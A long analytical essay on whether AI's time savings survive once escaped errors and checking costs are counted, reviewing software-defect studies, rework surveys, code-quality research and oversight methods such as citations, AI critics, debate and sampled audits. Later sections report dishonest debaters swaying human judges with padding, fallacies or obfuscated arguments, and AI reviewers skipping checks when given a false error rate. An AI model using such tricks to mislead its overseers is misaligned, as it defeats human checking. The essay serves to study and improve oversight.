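Nearly every version of the claim that software errors are harder to fix later goes back to the software engineer Barry Boehm, according to *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016). Boehm first reported the effect in 1976, and his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* made it famous. His data came from large systems built in the 1970s at companies such as IBM and the aerospace firm TRW. Later writers mostly repeated his figures. One paper on NASA projects listed nine sources for the claim, but only Boehm's book used data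 from real projects, and several of the others were made-up examples.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged their working time in minutes. The table shows how long it took to find a mistake in the requirements (the description of what the software should do), fix it and check the fix, depending on when the team removed it.

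| Stage at which the team removed the mistake | Median time | One in ten took longer than |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Code inspection | 13 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Testing single parts | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Testing the parts together | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Testing the whole system | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

These differences weren't statistically significant. Across all types of mistake, the only significant increase was for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes at the requirements review and 24 minutes when the team tested single parts. That is three times as long, far less than 100 times.

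The study is strong evidence against a general hundredfold increase during development, but a smaller increase is still quite possible. The times varied so much that a doubling would be hard to detect. Four groups of mistakes had data on testing the parts together, and in all four the median time was 40% to 154% higher at that stage than at the first.

The projects were also mostly small, with a median of six people working for 61 days, and Boehm had found a weaker effect in small projects. All the teams used a development method that emphasizes early reviews and was promoted by the institute where two of the researchers worked. Better programming tools may also have made late changes easier since the 1970s.

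The data stop before the software reaches its users, which is their biggest limitation for security flaws. Menzies and colleagues argue that this shouldn't matter much, because the older studies had reported steep increases even before release. That answers the claim about development well, but it doesn't cover what happens after release. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that bugs in large projects cost 137 and 117 times more after delivery than early on. Nobody can check those ratios, because the engineers didn't supply the data.

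A security flaw found late can take much more time to deal with, even if the repair itself takes no longer. Suppose a programmer needs 20 minutes to fix a flaw in a software library, whether before or after release. Before release, no other work is needed. If 2,000 companies already use the library and each needs half an hour to install the new version, the fix takes another 1,000 hours, or 3,000 times as long as the repair. These numbers are invented, and automatic updates could make the installation time tiny. The extra time depends on how many people have to update, which Menzies and colleagues didn't study.

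A security flaw can also do damage before it is fixed, because attackers may find it before the programmers do and can use it until the last user has installed the new version. If the furniture company discovers after three years that strangers could read its customers' invoices, a programmer might close the gap in ten minutes, but the company can't get back any invoices that somebody has already copied. The case for checking security before release therefore depends on how much harm an attacker could do in the meantime, not on Boehm's curve. For a program that handles payments or medical records, that harm could far exceed the cost of a careful review.

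## How far do late errors overstate the time that AI saves?

Suppose a programmer at the furniture company uses AI to write a refund page for the web shop in two hours instead of five, and records three hours saved. Four months later a customer complains about a wrong refund. Two colleagues spend six hours finding the fault, fixing it and repaying the other customers it affected. If the programmer wouldn't have made the same mistake by hand, the company has spent three more hours than it would have without AI. But the six hours are on the colleagues' timesheets, and nobody corrects the programmer's record of three hours saved.

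Lijo calls the programmer's record the *stopwatch view* of time saved. He prefers the *ledger view*, in which the time saved means little until somebody has also counted the errors that got through.

### The price at which AI stops paying

Lijo measures time and errors separately, then works out how expensive an error has to be before the saving disappears:

time saved = 1 − (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI)

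extra escaped errors = share of finished work containing an error with AI − the same share without AI

break-even price = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task

The measured time ends when the worker hands over the work. An auditor who doesn't know which workers used AI counts the errors in both groups' finished work.

In Lijo's example, AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks. It therefore saves time overall only if an escaped error takes less than ten hours (18/0.03 minutes) to deal with.

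| Later cost of one escaped error | Later cost per task | Real saving per task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 16.2 minutes |
| 300 minutes | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 600 minutes | 18 minutes | None |
| 1,200 minutes | 36 minutes | A loss of 18 minutes |

The measured saving is 18 minutes in every row. That is nearly right if an error takes an hour to fix, but twice the real saving if it takes five hours. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, the wrong brand recommendations would have cancelled out the time saved if each had taken only about 48 minutes to fix.

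The amount of time a wrong memo must waste to cancel out AI's savings depends heavily on how often people make mistakes without AI. With a one-hour check, the furniture company's director spends 114 minutes on the Polish memo instead of 600, but accepts a wrong memo about one time in seven. If her own memos were never wrong, AI would break even when each wrong memo wasted about 57 hours. If one in ten of her own memos were wrong, AI would add only about four errors per hundred memos, and the break-even point would rise to about 187 hours. Ten-year leases on shops that lose money would cost far more than 187 hours of work.

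If AI adds errors, an audit that misses some of them makes AI look better than it is. If the auditor in the 18-minute example missed half the errors in both groups, the true difference would be six errors per hundred, and AI would break even at 300 minutes lost per extra error instead of 600.

AI can also prevent errors, in which case timing the task alone understates the time saved. If AI saved 18 minutes per task and prevented three errors per hundred tasks, each of which would have taken up 600 minutes, the total saving would be 36 minutes per task. AI can even be worthwhile when it slows people down. Lijo cites a trial in which doctors using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning. A hospital might gladly accept the extra time in return for better reasoning.

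Lijo could calculate a price for only one of the published trade-offs between time and quality that he reviews, the one for consultants, because only that study reported quality as an error rate. He also doesn't measure what an escaped error costs, so a company that uses his method has to find that figure itself.

### When somebody else pays for the error

Lijo's model also gives a rough idea of how large the hidden cost should be. Suppose a worker needs five minutes of checking on average to find an error and ten minutes to fix it. An error that escapes takes somebody 600 minutes. If a draft still contains an error, each extra minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding it, which saves 590 minutes. She should therefore keep checking until the chance of a remaining error falls to about 0.85%, because

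0.0085 × 1/5 × 590 ≈ 1 minute

Beyond that point, another minute of checking saves less than a minute of later work. The errors the worker still misses add about five minutes of later work per task (0.0085 × 600). This figure is the same whether the AI gets 2% or 30% of drafts wrong, because a sensible worker checks for longer when more drafts are wrong. If she made no errors without AI, stopwatch timing would overstate the time AI saves her by only about five minutes per task.

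The overstatement is much larger if she trusts the AI too much. Suppose it gets 30% of drafts wrong and she believes the rate is 3%. She stops checking earlier, so her timesheet shows about 12 minutes less work per task. But ten times as many errors get past her, which raises the time lost to them from 5 to 51 minutes per task. Overall, she is about 34 minutes worse off per task.

She would check just as little if she knew the true error rate but counted only 69 of the 600 minutes because other people would spend the rest. In the formula, finding an error would save her 59 minutes instead of 590, which has the same effect as believing that errors are a tenth as common. This worries me more than overconfidence, because a company can correct a wrong belief by telling workers the error rate, but that won't help if they already know it and other people have to fix the errors.

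Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer is a small example of the same tradeoff. When he told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to 135 minutes of lost time later. Both figures use the times he had assigned in its instructions, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how much time such errors take up in an office.

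### What workers say about rework

*Rework* is time spent correcting or redoing work already handed over as finished. The best-known survey of it is in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, a Harvard Business Review article by Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025). "Workslop" is their name for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance. They wrote that it "transfers the effort from creator to receiver", as Gizmodo reports.

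BetterUp, which sells leadership coaching, ran the survey with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% of 1,150 full-time US desk workers had received workslop in the previous month, and each case took about two hours to deal with. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, which gives slightly different figures from 1,004 respondents, reports that dealing with each case took about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly.

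If that is right, a sender who saves an hour with AI can take up nearly two hours of a colleague's time. But the respondents had to guess which work was AI-generated, remember how long they had spent on it and estimate how long somebody else would have needed. They also described cases that had annoyed them enough to remember, and may not have noticed when AI wrote a good report.

BetterUp puts the cost of workslop at $186 per employee per month, and at $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers. Those figures match if the $186 applies only to the 40% of employees who received workslop, which makes the average about $75 per employee. If it applied to everyone, the total would be about $22 million. BetterUp has an interest in the problem looking serious, since it recommends its own coaching platform as a remedy.

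Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, commissioned a larger survey from Hanover Research in November 2025. It covered 3,200 people at companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Workday's *Beyond Productivity* reports that rework offsets about 37% of the time that AI saves, which Workday (2026) rounded up to "nearly 40%" in a press release. If workers thought they had saved ten hours, they would have saved only about 6.3 after rework, so their estimate would be 59% too high.

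Workday's 37% figure compares the time respondents estimated they saved by using AI themselves with the time they spent fixing poor AI output "received from others", according to the report's methods section. It doesn't measure how long people spend checking their own drafts, though Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) describes it as workers spending nearly 40% of their saved time on rewriting, fact-checking and correcting errors. Because the figure sets each person's savings against problems caused by colleagues, it makes sense as an average over a whole company but isn't very informative about any single worker.

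Neither survey subtracts the time people spent fixing colleagues' bad drafts before AI. Suppose a worker saves four hours a week with AI and spends an hour and a half fixing colleagues' AI output, roughly Workday's ratio. If she used to spend an hour a week fixing drafts the same colleagues wrote without AI, then AI has added only half an hour of rework, or about 12% of the time she saves.

Both surveys also leave out errors that nobody has noticed yet. The time actually lost to errors could therefore be more or less than 37% of the time saved, so I wouldn't use that figure to correct anyone's estimate.

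In METR's 2025 study, 16 experienced developers did 246 programming jobs, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. For 230 of the jobs, METR measured how long developers spent fixing their code after a reviewer had looked at it, rather than relying on recollection. Lijo's analysis of the data gives an average of 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without.

The difference could be chance, since the plausible range runs from 0.6 minutes less fixing with AI to 12.1 minutes more. The AI jobs were also expected to take 9% longer to begin with. Even if the extra five minutes are real, they are only about 5% of the time developers had forecast for an average job without AI. Reviewers had caught these errors, so we can't tell from them how many others got past review.

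### Output that people release and use

How much AI seems to help software developers depends on the stage at which their output is measured. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from one year earlier, most of whom would have had weaker tools or none.

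With the newest tools added to the older ones, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install. The researchers also found that the number of new apps had risen in four app marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps in the apps' first three months had not.

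A company that counted commits would therefore report six times the gain of one that counted releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the human work still needed to review, combine and publish the code. In their model, AI output can hardly replace human effort at those later stages, so the number of releases would be limited even if the supply of code were unlimited.

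This isn't the same as the time lost to escaped errors. A developer who writes three drafts of a feature and publishes one has produced extra code without letting an error through. A release can also contain more improvements than it used to, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. The study gives good reason to distrust lines of code as a measure of output, but it can't show how much of the remaining 30% will later need repair.

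### A gain that disappeared after two months

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for such repair work in open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It compared 806 of these projects with 1,380 similar ones that hadn't adopted Cursor. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months.

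The problems in the code lasted longer than the gain in speed. Warnings from automatic code-checking tools rose by 30%, and the code became 41% more complex by a standard measure. Projects with more warnings and more complex code later slowed down, and He and colleagues conclude that these problems were a major cause. A study of only the first month would have missed the later slowdown.

A warning isn't necessarily an error, and some of the lost speed may have another explanation. People often try a new tool when they are about to start a burst of work, and the burst would have ended anyway. The researchers reduced this problem by matching projects on their previous six months of activity, but they couldn't match on what developers were planning to do next. Half the projects had three contributors or fewer, and most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. Results could differ at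 a company with hundreds of developers and newer tools.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked them to use AI to double their output, measured in *pull requests*, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that other programmers can review before merging it into the project.

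The average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month, a factor of 2.09. Some of the increase may have had causes other than AI. The researchers' preferred estimate of the gain from AI, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is about 1.46 times.

The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, meaning changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly. It should have risen if AI had filled the company's software with obvious faults. Authors were more likely to open a bug fix in the same project soon after an AI-labelled change than after other changes, but they also opened more new features, which suggests that they were simply busier. The two increases differed by only 0.6 percentage points after 14 days.

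That is evidence against a large, immediate drop in quality, but weaker evidence against a moderate one. The margin of error on the 0.6 points, calculated from the published significance test, is about 2.4 points either way. The study could therefore have missed three extra fixes per hundred changes within two weeks, as many as the extra errors in Lijo's example.

The revert share can also fall just because output is growing. Suppose programmers eventually revert 2% of all changes, always six months after merging them, and output doubles in those six months. In a month with 2,000 new changes, they would revert 20 of the 1,000 changes from six months earlier. The share would be 1%, even though the quality of the code hadn't changed. Most reverts probably happen sooner, which makes the distortion smaller.

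Bug fixes are harder to interpret. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times the old level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. AI may have introduced more bugs, or it may have helped developers fix old ones they hadn't had time for. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they didn't have the company's list of reported problems. If bug fixes had grown only as fast as everything else, each developer would have made about 2.3 fewer per month, out of roughly 38 pull requests. So even if all the extra fixes repaired AI mistakes, they would account for only about 6% of the work, and most of the gain would remain.

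Meanwhile, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. This is a sensible way to save time if the automated reviewers work well, but if they miss errors that people used to catch, those errors may not appear in a two-week count of fixes. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss outages, code that is hard to maintain, and defects that surface later.

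### Three months after merging

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) collected 37,623 pull requests by AI agents and people in open-source projects and followed the merged ones for a longer period, 90 days.

| Author of the change | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

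Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could easily explain. Kraishan concludes that the debt people feared from AI code hasn't appeared within this period. If AI agents routinely added serious errors that surface within three months, these figures should be worse.

The comparison is rough, however. Kraishan searched for commits that seemed to undo something and that touched the file the pull request had changed most, so some of those commits may have undone a different change. Many of the Codex changes came from projects with no human changes in the sample. People also choose which jobs to give an agent and may keep the difficult ones for themselves.

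Other researchers report less favourable results. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites one study in which AI code lasted about as long as human code but needed more corrective work, and another in which programmers more often made a fix within 30 days of merging an AI change. Together with Kraishan's results, these suggest that the amount of early repair work varies by tool and project. I don't think they support the claim that this work usually cancels out the time saved.

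### How long a study has to wait

Whether two weeks or three months is long enough depends on the feedback delay. If errors surface at a steady rate with an average delay of D days, the share that people have noticed after t days is

1 − e^(−t/D)

| Average delay | Noticed after 14 days | Noticed after 90 days | Wait needed to notice 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days, like the voucher error in the web shop | 75% | Nearly all | 16 days |
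| 90 days | 14% | 63% | 145 days |
| One year | 4% | 22% | 1.6 years |
| 1,501 days, the average for the security flaws in Alexopoulos's study | 1% | 6% | 6.6 years |

A study therefore has to follow each piece of work for about 1.6 times the average delay to catch 80% of errors, and about three times the average delay to catch 95%. The company's 14-day count was long enough for faults that customers run into every week, but far too short for security flaws. Some errors can't surface until a fixed date. If the Polish memo overlooked a rent increase in the fifth year, a four-year study would miss it.

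A short study can still compare AI with people fairly if their errors take equally long to surface. With an average delay of one year, about 22% of each group's errors would surface within 90 days. If AI made twice as many errors as people, the study would still find about twice as many AI errors. It would need a larger sample than a longer study would, because fewer errors would have surfaced.

The comparison becomes misleading if AI's errors stay hidden for longer than people's. Suppose AI and people make the same number of errors, but human errors take an average of one year to be noticed and AI errors take two. After 90 days, people would have noticed 22% of the human errors but only 12% of the AI errors, so AI would seem to make about half as many. This is a realistic worry, because training against an imperfect judge can remove obvious errors and leave hidden ones. But nobody has measured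 whether AI's errors in real projects take longer to appear.

The same problem makes trends hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bug fixes back to the changes that caused the bugs and reports a decline over time, which it links to better AI models and more experienced reviewers. Both explanations are plausible, but there has also been less time to find the bugs in recent changes, so a decline can appear even when the code hasn't improved.

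To avoid this, researchers have to track every change for the same length of time, as Kraishan did for 90 days. The pull requests in his sample date from December 2024 to July 2025, so researchers could now repeat the count with a one-year window.

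## What can make these checks cheaper?

The furniture company's director can't wait years to learn whether the Polish memo was right, and checking it properly now takes nine hours. She could spend less time if the AI attached its evidence to the memo, or if other AI systems looked for flaws in it. If she had hundreds of similar memos, she could check a sample and trust the rest. She could also start using the memo and keep looking for errors. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on questions with known answers, but nobody yet knows whether the memo is right.

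### Attach the evidence to the answer

A fact is quicker to check when the AI quotes the passage it came from, and a profit estimate is quicker to check when the spreadsheet shows every formula. The checker doesn't have to search for the source or guess how the AI got its result.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) timed 162 people as they judged answers that an AI had taken from three articles about threatened animals. The answers covered points such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI-written justification of the answer.

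| What people saw | Time per answer | Answers judged correctly | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | About 26% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | About 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | About 60% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. The paragraphs cut the time by 28% with no clear loss of accuracy. The explanations cut it by 45%, but people who read them accepted three in five of the wrong answers. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because the same people also accepted nearly all the right answers. If only 3% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have scored about 96% and the full-article group 90%, so a company that measured only accuracy would choose the explanations.

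An ordinary search method can pick out matching paragraphs, so this kind of evidence takes little work to set up. It may help less with longer answers. For lists and summaries, people were more accurate with the full article than with the explanation. They also seemed slightly less accurate with the paragraphs than with the article, although that difference could be chance. The participants were members of the public reading short news articles, and professionals who know their sources might rely less on the explanations.

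For calculations, Cook suggests consistency checks, such as confirming that the money going into a transaction equals the money coming out. These checks are easy to write, but work that passes them can still be wrong. For example, the profits of the individual Polish shops should add up to the total in the memo, but they would still add up if every rent were too low. Formal proofs establish much more, but Cook calls them extremely tedious and expensive for people to write, so they make sense mainly when the AI writes the proof as well as the result. Somebody still has to check that the proof addresses the right question.

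Evidence also helps only if people look at it, and they often don't. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded how people used the references in AI answers. ChatGPT's users were the most active, but they held the cursor over only about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Most people were satisfied with the answers anyway. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues gave people answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, and trusted them less once they had checked the citations.

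Better citation design can help. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes citations that open in steps, from the claim to an excerpt and then to the sources that the excerpt cites. Participants who used them corrected AI-written claims substantially better than participants who used a tool for chatting with papers. Both groups put in about the same effort, so the design improved the corrections without saving time.

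Quoted passages can help a reader check the claims in a draft, but not find studies that the AI left out. The education charity's researcher needed about 30 hours to check her literature review, including 8 to match claims to sources. If quoted passages cut those 8 hours to 2, her checking ratio would fall only from 0.76 to 0.61, because she would still have to search the literature for missing studies. The AI could also attach a record of its search terms and the studies it rejected. She might then notice a term it should have tried, but the record can't list studies that the search never found.

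### Have other AI systems look for flaws

Confirming a flaw is often much easier than finding it, as Leike argued about bugs. A second AI system can therefore save time by listing possible flaws in the draft for a person to judge.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing text or deleting sentences. He then gave the papers to eleven AI reviewers, some of them versions of the same model. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper, and the weakest found 30. All eleven together found 93. The *British Medical Journal* reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors planted for them, though the papers and errors were different.

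All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one of them, Litvak had removed from a paper the details of the study's advance registration and the statement that the authors had reported every measure they took. Without that statement, a reader should wonder whether they tried many measures and published the ones that worked. So AI critics seem to be weakest at finding what is missing, which attached evidence can't show either.

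The counts are approximate because an AI decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. He also didn't measure how many comments were wrong, and GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find 71 planted errors.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms that AI and human reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained about nine on average, so it may have scored well partly by leaving out its weaker points. All the AI reviewers tested made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. They often misjudged the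 conventions of a subfield or lost track of details in long supplements.

Somebody therefore has to check the critic. *EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts check an AI system that rates teaching videos. The experts noticed 44% of the errors researchers had planted in its ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

### Let two AI systems argue

In *debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth against an equally able opponent. The person then needs to understand only the points in dispute.

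Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people. Each person chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical subject, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. They answered before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each debate had at most 600 words, so a person could read it in a few minutes.

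Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be chance. Debate therefore seems to help people more than a single AI arguing one side does. But 57.6% is 53 correct verdicts out of 92, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started with unusually low accuracy, so part of the rise may be a return to the average.

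Combining several people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. That is a clearer gain, but more than a third of the combined verdicts were still wrong, and several people had to work on each question.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study, found a similar advantage for debate over a single adviser. Among people judging claims about COVID-19, those who read debates did 10% better than those who consulted one AI. People with mainstream beliefs gained 15.2 percentage points, while those who started out sceptical gained 4.7.

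A debater can also win with tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories and asked 369 people for verdicts. When one side used padding, jargon, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression, verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

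People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the truthful side always went first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it went first may have been easier. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling judges to look at such evidence might help, but nobody has tested this.

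A dishonest debater can also use a long argument to break an easy question into many difficult ones, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The opponent may know that the argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. For example, a debater could easily hide a mistake in a profit forecast for Poland that depends on 80 small assumptions. The paper proposes different rules, under which the second debater estimates how likely each part is to be true, but these rules also exclude some correct arguments.

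*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests that AI systems should work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. Suppose one AI recommends the Polish shops, another advises against them, and they trace their disagreement to the rent in Warsaw. The director can settle that point with a ten-minute call to a property agent. This could save her a great deal of work where the systems disagree, but it won't alert her to a competitor that both have overlooked.

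### AI systems make the same mistakes

A company might let AI systems do the judging too, and accept a memo when ten of them approve it. Their agreement is stronger evidence that the memo is good if they make their mistakes independently.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. A correlation of 0 would mean that one judge's errors reveal nothing about another's, and 1 would mean that they always fail together. The number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is about

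n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Adding judges doesn't help much. With the same correlation, even a thousand would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Choosing better judges may not help either. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, on work scored against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, though some of those may be cases where the human raters disagreed rather than true errors.

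Litvak's results also show that AI systems tend to miss the same errors. All eleven systems missed the same seven of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed any given error about 0.015% of the time, so even one such error would have been surprising. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two AI reviewers of the same paper raised overlapping points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

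Using several systems still helps when collecting possible flaws, because a flaw makes the list if any one of them notices it. Litvak got from 71 errors to 93 this way. But a person would have to sort through the eleven systems' combined comments, about 364 per paper, many of them duplicates. The systems' agreement that a draft is sound is much weaker evidence, because they would also agree if the draft had a flaw they all tend to miss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes this argument when it warns that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence.

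Mixing models seems to reduce the problem a little. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discuss it. Panels that mixed models from several companies improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion, while single-model panels went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. For the memo, a person who knows furniture shops would probably add more independent information than an eleventh model.

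### Check a sample and rely on the record

Companies usually test only some of the screws they buy, and if the supplier's record is good, they use the rest untested. Lijo works out when it makes sense to check AI drafts this way.

In his example, where an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 if it escapes, a worker should stop checking once the chance of a remaining error falls to about 0.85%. That limit is the time it takes to find an error divided by the time that finding it saves. If the share q of wrong drafts is below the limit from the start, checking doesn't pay at all:

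q < 5/590 ≈ 0.85%

Nobody knows an AI system's error rate in advance, so the company has to check some drafts thoroughly and count the errors. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold, it needs to check 352 drafts and find no errors (the rule of three approximates this number as 3/0.0085).

The threshold depends heavily on what an escaped error costs. The other rows in this table apply Lijo's formulas to different costs.

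| Time lost to one escaped error | Checking stops paying below | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 29 |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 352 |
| 100 hours | 0.083% | About 3,600 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.0083% | About 36,000 |

The audits take a long time when the work is hard to check. If each took nine hours, as it does for the memo, 352 audits would take 3,168 hours. A company that commissions ten such memos a year would need about 35 years to have enough of them to audit. An audit also has to find nearly every error, or the AI will look more reliable than it is.

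A good system can easily fail the test. One with a true error rate of 0.4%, well below the threshold, would have only a 24% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. After one error, the company would need about 560 audits in total to reach the same confidence.

The calculation also assumes that the audited drafts resemble the ones the company stops checking. Suppose 98% of a company's tasks are routine, and the AI gets 0.1% of those wrong. The other 2% are unusual, and it gets 30% of those wrong. The average error rate is about 0.7%, so the company could stop checking altogether, despite the high error rate on unusual tasks. If people could recognize the unusual tasks, they could check only those. But the Boston Consulting Group experiment suggests that people can't always tell which tasks an AI does badly.

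Averages also fail when a rare error could ruin the company. Time saved on other tasks can make up for a mistake that wastes 600 minutes, but no amount of saved time can make up for one that bankrupts the company.

Where sampling does work, the company has to keep doing it, because providers update their models. Suppose an office produces 100 drafts a week and audits five of them. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the office would take four weeks on average to find the first error. Sampling measures errors but prevents few of them, so by then the office would have sent out about 20 wrong drafts.

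People and AI reviewers can also rely on an inaccurate record. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the financial briefs when he told it that 3% of drafts had errors, and in none when he told it the true rate of 30%.

The reviewer was still as good at recognizing errors, and it corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it. But it looked up fewer lines, and it tended to check everything or nothing. In a test with several stated error rates, it looked up either all nine figures or none in 96% of its reviews. Given the costs in its instructions, a full check was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong, and the reviewer switched from checking nothing to checking everything close to that rate.

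Warning the reviewer hardly helped. Lijo told it to treat claims about past performance as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. A company that gives an AI reviewer an error rate should therefore make sure the rate comes from real audits of similar work.

The same experiment shows when a record is worth having. The model that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 drafts, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%, assuming the drafts are independent. This is below 4.5%, so the company in this example could have skipped the review. It could find this out with little work because every figure in the briefs had a known correct value.

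### Keep searching after accepting the work

People can keep looking for errors in a draft after they accept it. Software runs for years, and a model released next year may find faults that today's reviewers and tests missed. In the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, programmers fixed only 22% of security flaws within a year. If an annual AI search found half of the remaining flaws (a rate invented for illustration), 61% would be gone after the first year.

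Software suits this method because a report can include the input that makes the program fail. In an example from Kim and colleagues, an AI reviewer pointed out an error in the code submitted with a physical-science paper. The error could crash the program once it had stored several nearly identical molecular shapes. The reviewer quoted the relevant lines of code and a warning from the software library's documentation, and described a small test that triggered the failure. A programmer can run such a test instead of studying the whole program.

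Reports without a test take much longer to confirm. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes on each. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments on each of Litvak's papers, at a cost of 30 cents per paper. At that rate, a person would need roughly eight hours to go through the comments on one paper, nearly three times Leike's estimate for an ordinary review. A person who already knew the paper could work faster and skip obviously trivial comments.

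Searching old work mostly takes human time, and the time grows with the number of reports. A small team of volunteers who maintain a free software library might get more reports in a day than they can confirm in a month. They can ask for a working test with every report and set aside the reports that lack one, but some of those will describe real flaws. Attackers can run the same search on public code and need to confirm only one flaw, while the maintainers have to deal with all of them.

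Searching later helps only if somebody can still act on the findings. A programmer can repair the web shop, and the charity can add a missing study to its review before it advises the next school. But if the furniture company signs ten-year leases for all its Polish shops at once, finding a mistake in the memo a year later won't release it from the leases. The company could open one shop first and keep checking the memo's assumptions about rents and customers before it signs the other leases. The director could also check the memo against the first shop's results, although one shop is a very small sample.

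## What do costly checks imply for forecasts of transformative AI?

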